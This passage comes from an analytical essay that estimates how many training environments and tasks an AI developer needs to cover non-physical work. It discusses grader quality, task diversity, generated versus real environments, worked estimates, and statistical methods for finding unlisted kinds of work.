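Tasks that people have carefully prepared are often faulty too. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with handwritten checks. On 36 of 106 tasks, a correct solution with one piece removed still got full marks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of another programming benchmark, repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks (66%). These figures measure different faults, so they don't show whether people or models write better graders. But a developer who generates a million tasks has far more graders to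 check. Epoch AI interviewed people who build environments and found that maintaining good quality checks was already one of the hard parts of scaling up.

*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most severe selection so far, which kept 127 of 47,678 public command-line environments, or 0.3%. Each of the 127 had a working solution, passed a quality review, and was hard for Claude Opus 5, which succeeded in at most four of eight attempts and took at least 30 turns on average. Many of the rejected environments may have been sound but too easy, so the 0.3% is not the share that worked properly, but it does show how little of a large public collection may be useful for training a frontier model.

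### Why a million tasks may add little coverage

A task statement counts only once towards coverage, however many training tasks represent it. Suppose a generator chooses at random among m equally likely kinds of work. After n tasks, the expected number of kinds it has covered is

m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ)

If a generator draws on 500 kinds of work (m = 500), its first 1,000 tasks cover about 432 of them, and the next 999,000 cover the other 68. To cover more than 500, the developer needs a generator that draws on more kinds of work.

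*SWE-Universe* is an extreme case, with 807,693 tasks that mostly involve fixing software. Software developers earn 2.3% of US wages, and fixing bugs is only part of their job. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a system that could raise the count further by planting vast numbers of different bugs in a single project.

| Collection | Training tasks or environments | What they draw on | Average per source |
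|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Universe* | 807,693 | 52,960 software projects | 15 |
| *Cowork-Gym* | 64,888 | 14 types of setting | 4,635 |
| *CUA-GYM* | 32,112 | 110 applications | 292 |
| *Gym-Anything* | 12,103 | 200 applications | 61 |

We can't rank the collections in the table because their sources differ too much in size, but each collection's total is many times its number of sources.

Environments that span many industries can still be repetitive. *AgentMercury* (2026) generates business environments, and the 3,200 tasks it used for training span 2,313 environments and 1,438 industries. But those environments use only 93 combinations of services, or about one for every 25. A florist and a bakery may count as two industries even if the agent does exactly the same thing in both.

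Developers try to remove near-duplicates. In *CUA-GYM*, the generator must rewrite an instruction if its meaning is too close to an earlier one or if it shares more than half of its four-word sequences with one. But these rules compare wording, and Zhu and colleagues point out that most diversity checks look at task descriptions or subject areas, which may not reflect the abilities a model learns. "Reconcile the florist's account" and "Find the errors in the bakery's ledger" could pass a wording check and still give the agent the same practice.

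He and colleagues found that changing only the contents of an environment, such as its starting data, helped little, with an exponent α of only 0.07 in their formula. Ten times as many versions would eliminate about 15% of the removable failure, while doubling the number of worlds would eliminate 26%. Their generator for mathematics and coding could produce only 384 distinct structures, so when their plan called for 500 environments, they had to reuse some structures in different worlds.

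*CompoWorld* (2026) describes getting more variety by joining existing services, such as a calendar and a payment system, into new environments. A set of 100 services has 161,700 possible groups of three, though many would make no sense together. Agents could use the combined environments to practice work that needs several applications, which they can't do when each application is in a separate environment. They still can't learn to use a payroll system this way unless the set includes one.

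### Does generation remove the bottleneck?

In the September 2025 essay, Greenblatt argued that better environments were unlikely to cause a sudden jump in AI progress. AI companies had been improving their environments for some time, so those improvements were already part of the trend. Greenblatt also expected the effect of AI-built environments to grow gradually, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. Greenblatt guessed that models were about three years away from building high-quality environments mostly by themselves.

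Some readers disagreed. One doubted that existing trends already account for everything, given that AI companies are short of people and of ways to test their ideas. Another, commenting on Redwood Research's blog, thought automated environment building could plausibly lead to recursive self-improvement, with better models building better environments that train still better models. Greenblatt accepted that this loop could speed up progress but saw no particular reason to expect it soon.

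Evidence from 2026 suggests that automation came faster than Greenblatt expected, at least for building environments. Agents set up most of the 200 applications in *Gym-Anything* and built hundreds of thousands of coding tasks for *SWE-Universe*. Many of the results had the faults described above, so "mediocre" may still fairly describe what models produce without checks. The results are often good enough to train on when a second agent audits them and a test runs the code.

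METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which is also evidence against the expectation of a steady trend. But AI now does so much of Anthropic's research that no one can tell from this finding how much of the speedup came from generated environments.

Two experiments tested parts of the loop directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, trained a single model both to design environments and to solve them. For each environment, the model also writes a hint, and its reward as a designer is

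reward = average score with the hint − average score without it

If the model scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the designer's reward is 0.5. The model scores 0 both times in an impossible environment and 1 both times in a trivial one, so the designer gets no reward for either. This encourages the model to design environments just beyond what it can already do. The larger model that Liu and colleagues trained scored an average of 5.3 points higher on eight outside benchmarks than the best alternative trained on fixed environments.

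Fan and colleagues had agents make existing environments harder by adding steps, requiring rarer skills, or using less familiar situations. Each new version had to have a working solution and reject an empty attempt. When the agents could make large changes, the success rates of three strong models fell to zero within 15 generations. So models can keep producing tasks too hard for today's models, and the supply of difficult work need not run out as agents improve.

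Both methods still needed material from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found it critical to give the designer documents from a large collection of text, and Fan and colleagues started with a pool of 500 environments. A study by He and colleagues measured how performance changes when generated environments replace real ones. With the total number of environments fixed, performance fell 5% below training on real environments alone once there were 9.4 generated environments for every real one. For training tasks, the same drop came at a ratio of 3.4. The experiments used small models and tested mostly programming and tool use. If the 9.4 ratio held for office work, a developer who wanted 10,600 environments would still need about 1,000 real ones to keep the drop to 5%.

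Generation has therefore greatly reduced the cost of building environments, particularly for software, where GitHub supplies millions of problems with their solutions. There is no similar public archive of bank reconciliations with the original errors, the corrections and the bookkeeper's reasons for them. Companies have these records but seldom share them. A developer who wants to cover bookkeeping could generate a thousand ledgers in an afternoon, but might benefit more from paying for access to a few real ones and for bookkeepers to check the graders.

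## A worked estimate and how to test it

The formula gives anything from about 120 environments to about 120,000, with a middle case of about 1,900. Most of that range comes from k, the number of task statements one environment can stand for, which researchers have measured only indirectly and mostly with small models. At $58 for a generated environment with 300 training tasks, even 120,000 environments would cost about $7 million. If generated environments are good enough, the number a developer needs therefore depends much more on the work than on the budget.

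### Working the formula through

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored 17,893 task statements, and 56.1% of them passed the test for work that doesn't need a body. That leaves about 10,000 statements. (The same share of the current O\*NET release is 10,600, but the round number makes the arithmetic easier to follow.)

The other three inputs are assumptions. The middle case uses a k of 12.5, which is the value for a group of 47 statements when training on one produces a quarter of the possible gain on the others. It uses a firm multiplier f of 2, and it adds 20% for unlisted work:

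10,000 ÷ 12.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 1,920

| Case | k | f | Environments for listed work | With 20% for unlisted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sharing, no firm variants | 100 | 1 | 100 | 120 |
| Middle case | 12.5 | 2 | 1,600 | 1,920 |
| One environment per statement | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| One per statement, ten firm variants | 1 | 10 | 100,000 | 120,000 |

In the middle case, the 20% adds 320 environments, which is enough for 13% more task statements, the highest share suggested by the growth of new job titles, plus one environment for each of Upwork's 64 categories of freelance project. But the number of project categories doesn't shrink when more statements share each environment, so with a k of 100, the same two allowances would add 77 environments instead of the 20 that the 20% provides, for a total of 177.

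The middle case may not be the most likely, because its k counts partial improvement. Under the stricter rule that an agent must reach 80% of the gain from direct training, k falls to 1 and the total rises to 24,000. The transfer ratio comes from an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues with a small model, and larger models may transfer better.

### What moves the answer

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

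| Input | Range | Environments | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing factor (k) | 100 to 1 | 240 to 24,000 | 100 |
| Firm multiplier (f) | 1 to 10 | 960 to 9,600 | 10 |
| Statements that pass the digital filter | 2,131 to 10,000 | 409 to 1,920 | 4.7 |
| Allowance for unlisted work | 0% to 40% | 1,600 to 2,240 | 1.4 |

Suppose each input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale. Then k accounts for 73% of the variance in the answer, f for 18%, the filter for 8%, and unlisted work for less than 1%. If there is money for only one study, it should measure transfer.

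Even the 8% probably exaggerates the effect of the filter, because Shao and colleagues' list of 2,131 statements also leaves out a lot of computer work. Using the 5,806 statements that involve computer use instead would give 1,115 environments, so the choice between reasonable filters changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

All these totals assume the developer wants to cover everything. By the earlier rough calculation, about 6% of task statements account for half of all wages. If non-physical work is equally concentrated, about 115 environments (6% of 1,920) would cover half the wages.

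That is probably too low, because each statement on a shorter list has fewer others to share an environment with. If the valuable 6% were scattered evenly, a group of 47 statements would contain about three of them. The same transfer ratio would then give a k of about 1.5, and the developer would need about 1,000 environments. The true number depends on how often the best-paid occupations' statements fall into the same groups, which an estimator can check from the wage weights and the groupings.

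### Converting environments into training tasks

Wang and colleagues built about 292 training tasks per application for *CUA-GYM*, and Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck built about 61 for *Gym-Anything*. At those ratios, the middle case needs between 117,000 and 561,000 training tasks. The smallest case needs 7,300 to 35,000, and the largest needs 7 million to 35 million.

These ratios reflect what builders chose to make, not how much practice an agent needs. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) used a much higher ratio, generating 7,168 tasks for each of 64 apps. They trained 849 models on different selections of this data to compare the effect of adding apps with that of adding tasks.

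With a total of 64 to 512 tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model did best when the tasks came from eight apps. From 4,096 tasks upward, it clearly did best with all 64 apps. Eight apps with 512 tasks and 64 apps with 4,096 tasks both have 64 tasks per app, which suggests a rough rule of writing about 60 tasks for each app before adding another. The rule also fits the *CUA-GYM* experiment, where extra data helped more than extra apps.

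The rule may not hold for office work. The 64 apps cover eight mostly consumer categories, such as shopping, music and fitness, and the models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, not by reinforcement learning. The apps also had plenty of unused material, since even 1,024 tasks per app used only 51% of the tools in the median app.

### Comparing published counts

Two recent collections for office work contain far more "environments" than the middle case, but they count each task as an environment. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes 16,665 tasks across 40 professional domains, each with a folder of real files for the agent to work on. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 112,686 tasks for 612 occupations and gives the same number of environments.

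| Collection | Unit | Number of units | Training tasks | Tasks per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szot and colleagues | Generated apps | 64 | 458,752 | 7,168 |
| *EnvFactory* | Sets of working tools | 85 | 2,575 | 30 |
| *CUA-GYM* | Applications | 110 | 32,112 | 292 |
| *Gym-Anything* | Applications | 200 | 12,103 | 61 |
| *Agent-World* | Databases with tools | 1,978 | About 5,000 for reinforcement learning | 2.5 |
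| *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* | Folders of work files | 16,665 | 16,665 | 1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Work requests with their files | 112,686 | 112,686 | 1 |

Counts for the same collection can also differ. Wang and colleagues count 7,277 tasks in 193 environments for *Gym-Anything*, or about 38 per environment, rather than 12,103 tasks in 200.

*Agent-World* has 1,978 environments, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports generating 1,827 for general agent training. Both counts are close to the middle case, but this is a coincidence, because the middle case counts environments chosen to represent a whole economy's non-physical work and neither collection was designed to do that.

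The comparison with *WorkFactory* is more informative because *WorkFactory* started partly from occupations. Its 112,686 tasks are nearly the 117,000 that the middle case needs at *Gym-Anything*'s ratio. They average 184 per occupation, or roughly 15 for each non-physical statement in a typical occupation. In principle, there are now enough tasks to cover most office occupations, but nobody knows how many of the statements those tasks represent, or how well.

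Barnett and colleagues forecast training on "thousands of diverse environments", which also fits the middle case. Their forecast of about 10,000 years of practice fits less easily. They count years of continuous work, so 10,000 years is about 88 million hours. If each task takes a person seven hours, the average in GDPval, those hours cover 12.5 million tasks. Spread over 1,920 environments, that is about 6,500 tasks each, close to the number Szot and colleagues generated per app but more than 20 times the number per environment in *CUA-GYM*.

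### Plotting success against the number of environments

An estimate of N predicts how an agent's performance should improve as developers add environments. Researchers can test the prediction with the experiment proposed earlier, which trains agents on 50, 500 and 5,000 environments and tests them on occupations left out of training.

Suppose an untrained agent completes 20% of the tasks in the left-out occupations, and an agent trained directly on those occupations completes 70%. The other agents score as follows.

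| Training environments | Success in left-out occupations | Share of the gain from direct training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 20% |
| 500 | 45% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 47% | 54% |

This result would be strong evidence against the smallest case, in which about 120 environments are enough for everything. The flat end of the curve wouldn't show that 500 are enough either, because almost half of the possible gain would still be missing. More likely, the last 4,500 environments repeat the kinds of work in the first 500, and the developer needs a different source.

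Szot and colleagues' results suggest a formula for such a curve:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

Here A is the number of apps, S is the number of starting databases per instruction, D is the amount of distracting data, and T is the number of tasks per app. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the researchers fit the constants to the results. The first factor sets a ceiling on performance, and the second determines how close the agent gets to it. So writing more tasks for the same apps can't raise the ceiling.

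They fitted the formula without the quarter of training runs that used the most computing, then predicted those runs' scores. The average error was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks. Researchers could do the same with occupations by publishing a prediction for 5,000 environments before running the experiment.

But the formula can't be right for a whole economy as it stands. It treats doubling the number of apps the same as doubling the number of databases for each instruction, and an agent trained on a shopping app won't learn to run a payroll, however many databases the app has.

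The choice of test matters as much as the formula. Training on Szot and colleagues' full data set raised the 9-billion-parameter model's success on four new apps from 1.5% to 64%, but the same generator made both the new apps and the training apps. A test for the economy should therefore use work from real employers. It should also weight occupations by wages, because a simple average can depend on one area. In *Agent-World*, for example, success on web search rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for half of the total gain across the four test areas.

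Researchers also have to keep everything else about the training fixed. Zeng and colleagues trained models to imitate a stronger "teacher" model. On GDPval tasks, switching to a better teacher raised the trained model's Elo rating by 235 points, and better planning and repair of the environments added 81. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons. A 235-point lead means winning about 79% of them, and an 81-point lead about 61%. If the teacher improved partway through an experiment, the curve could keep rising even if the extra environments were useless. Zeng and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from extra tasks but reached diminishing returns sooner, so the experiment needs models of more than one size.

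### Asking workers whether covered work is really covered

Training agents on thousands of environments is expensive. A cheaper test is to show the environments to people who do the work.

Suppose someone estimates that a collection of training environments covers 80% of wages. To test this, they draw 200 of the covered task statements, with probability proportional to wage weight. For each statement, people in the occupation review the matching instructions, files and graders, and judge whether someone who could do only those training tasks could do most of the described work at the reviewer's workplace. If the answer is yes for 120 of the 200, then about 60% of the wages counted as covered really are, give or take 7 percentage points, and the collection covers about 48% of all wages instead of 80%.

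Some reviewers may approve anything that looks professional. To catch this, the estimator can include a few statements paired with training tasks from an unrelated job. At least two people should judge each statement, since experts often disagree about the quality of work. The estimator should also check some statements marked as uncovered, because the matching software may have missed training tasks that cover them.

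Reviewers should be able to open the files as well as read the instructions, because generated files can make a task unrealistically easy. For example, a bookkeeper might accept the instruction "find the unexplained payment" but reject the task if the folder held only the payment record and its receipt. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* compares folders of real files from the web with folders that a language model generated for the same kinds of work. The real folders had 5.4 times as many files and averaged 279 kilobytes, compared with 21.5 for the generated ones. In the generated folders, most of the relevant information was in a few obvious files.

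### Estimating how much work nobody has listed

Asking workers about O\*NET's statements can't reveal work that O\*NET leaves out. Finding that work requires a random sample of real work requests and a way to judge how much the sample has missed.

The statistician I. J. Good published such a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort the requests into kinds, and count the kinds that appear exactly once. Then

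chance that the next request is a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ total requests

A request picked at random from the sample differs in kind from all the others only if its kind appears exactly once. The share of such requests therefore estimates how often the next request will be of a kind not yet seen.

Suppose an estimator collects 1,000 requests and finds 250 kinds of work.

| Times a kind appears | Kinds | Requests |
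|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 80 | 780 |
| Twice | 50 | 100 |
| Once | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 250 | 1,000 |

The chance that the next request is a new kind is 120 ÷ 1,000, or 12%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Even if a developer built an environment for every kind of request in the sample, about 12% of future requests would have no matching environment.

The developer can use the same reasoning to decide which environments are worth building. The 50 kinds seen twice make up 100 of the 1,000 requests. Removing any one of those requests would leave its kind seen only once, so kinds seen once should account for about 10% of future requests. About 12% should come from kinds not yet seen, which leaves 78% for the 130 kinds seen at least twice. Building those 130 environments first would therefore give 78% coverage, and the next 120 would add only 10 points.

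A related formula, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, gives a minimum for the number of kinds still unseen:

unseen kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice)

Here that is 120² ÷ 100, or 144, so there are probably at least 394 kinds in all. The smallest case implies 120 kinds of work and the middle case 960, before allowing for differences between firms. A minimum of 394 would be consistent with the middle case, but it would rule out the smallest unless practice carried over strongly from one kind to another.

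The result depends on what counts as a kind. Sorting every request into "writing", "calculating" or "communicating" would leave no kind that appears only once, so the estimated chance of new work would be zero. The earlier rule for deciding whether two task statements can share an environment would work for requests too. Two people should sort the requests separately to see how much their counts differ.

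The sample also has to come from the work the estimate covers. A thousand requests from one bank would only show how often that bank needs something new, and requests to a chatbot would leave out work that people don't yet give to AI. A better method is to pick random paid hours from workers across the economy, with each hour's chance of being picked proportional to its wage, and ask what each person was doing. The 12% would then be a share of wages instead of a share of requests, so a request that takes a month would count for more than one that takes a minute.

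Developers can use the same calculation to decide when a generator is producing too few new kinds of task. If only five kinds appear exactly once in a random sample of 1,000 generated tasks, the chance that the next task is a new kind is about 0.5%. Another thousand tasks would then add at most about five new kinds, so giving the generator different source material would be more useful.
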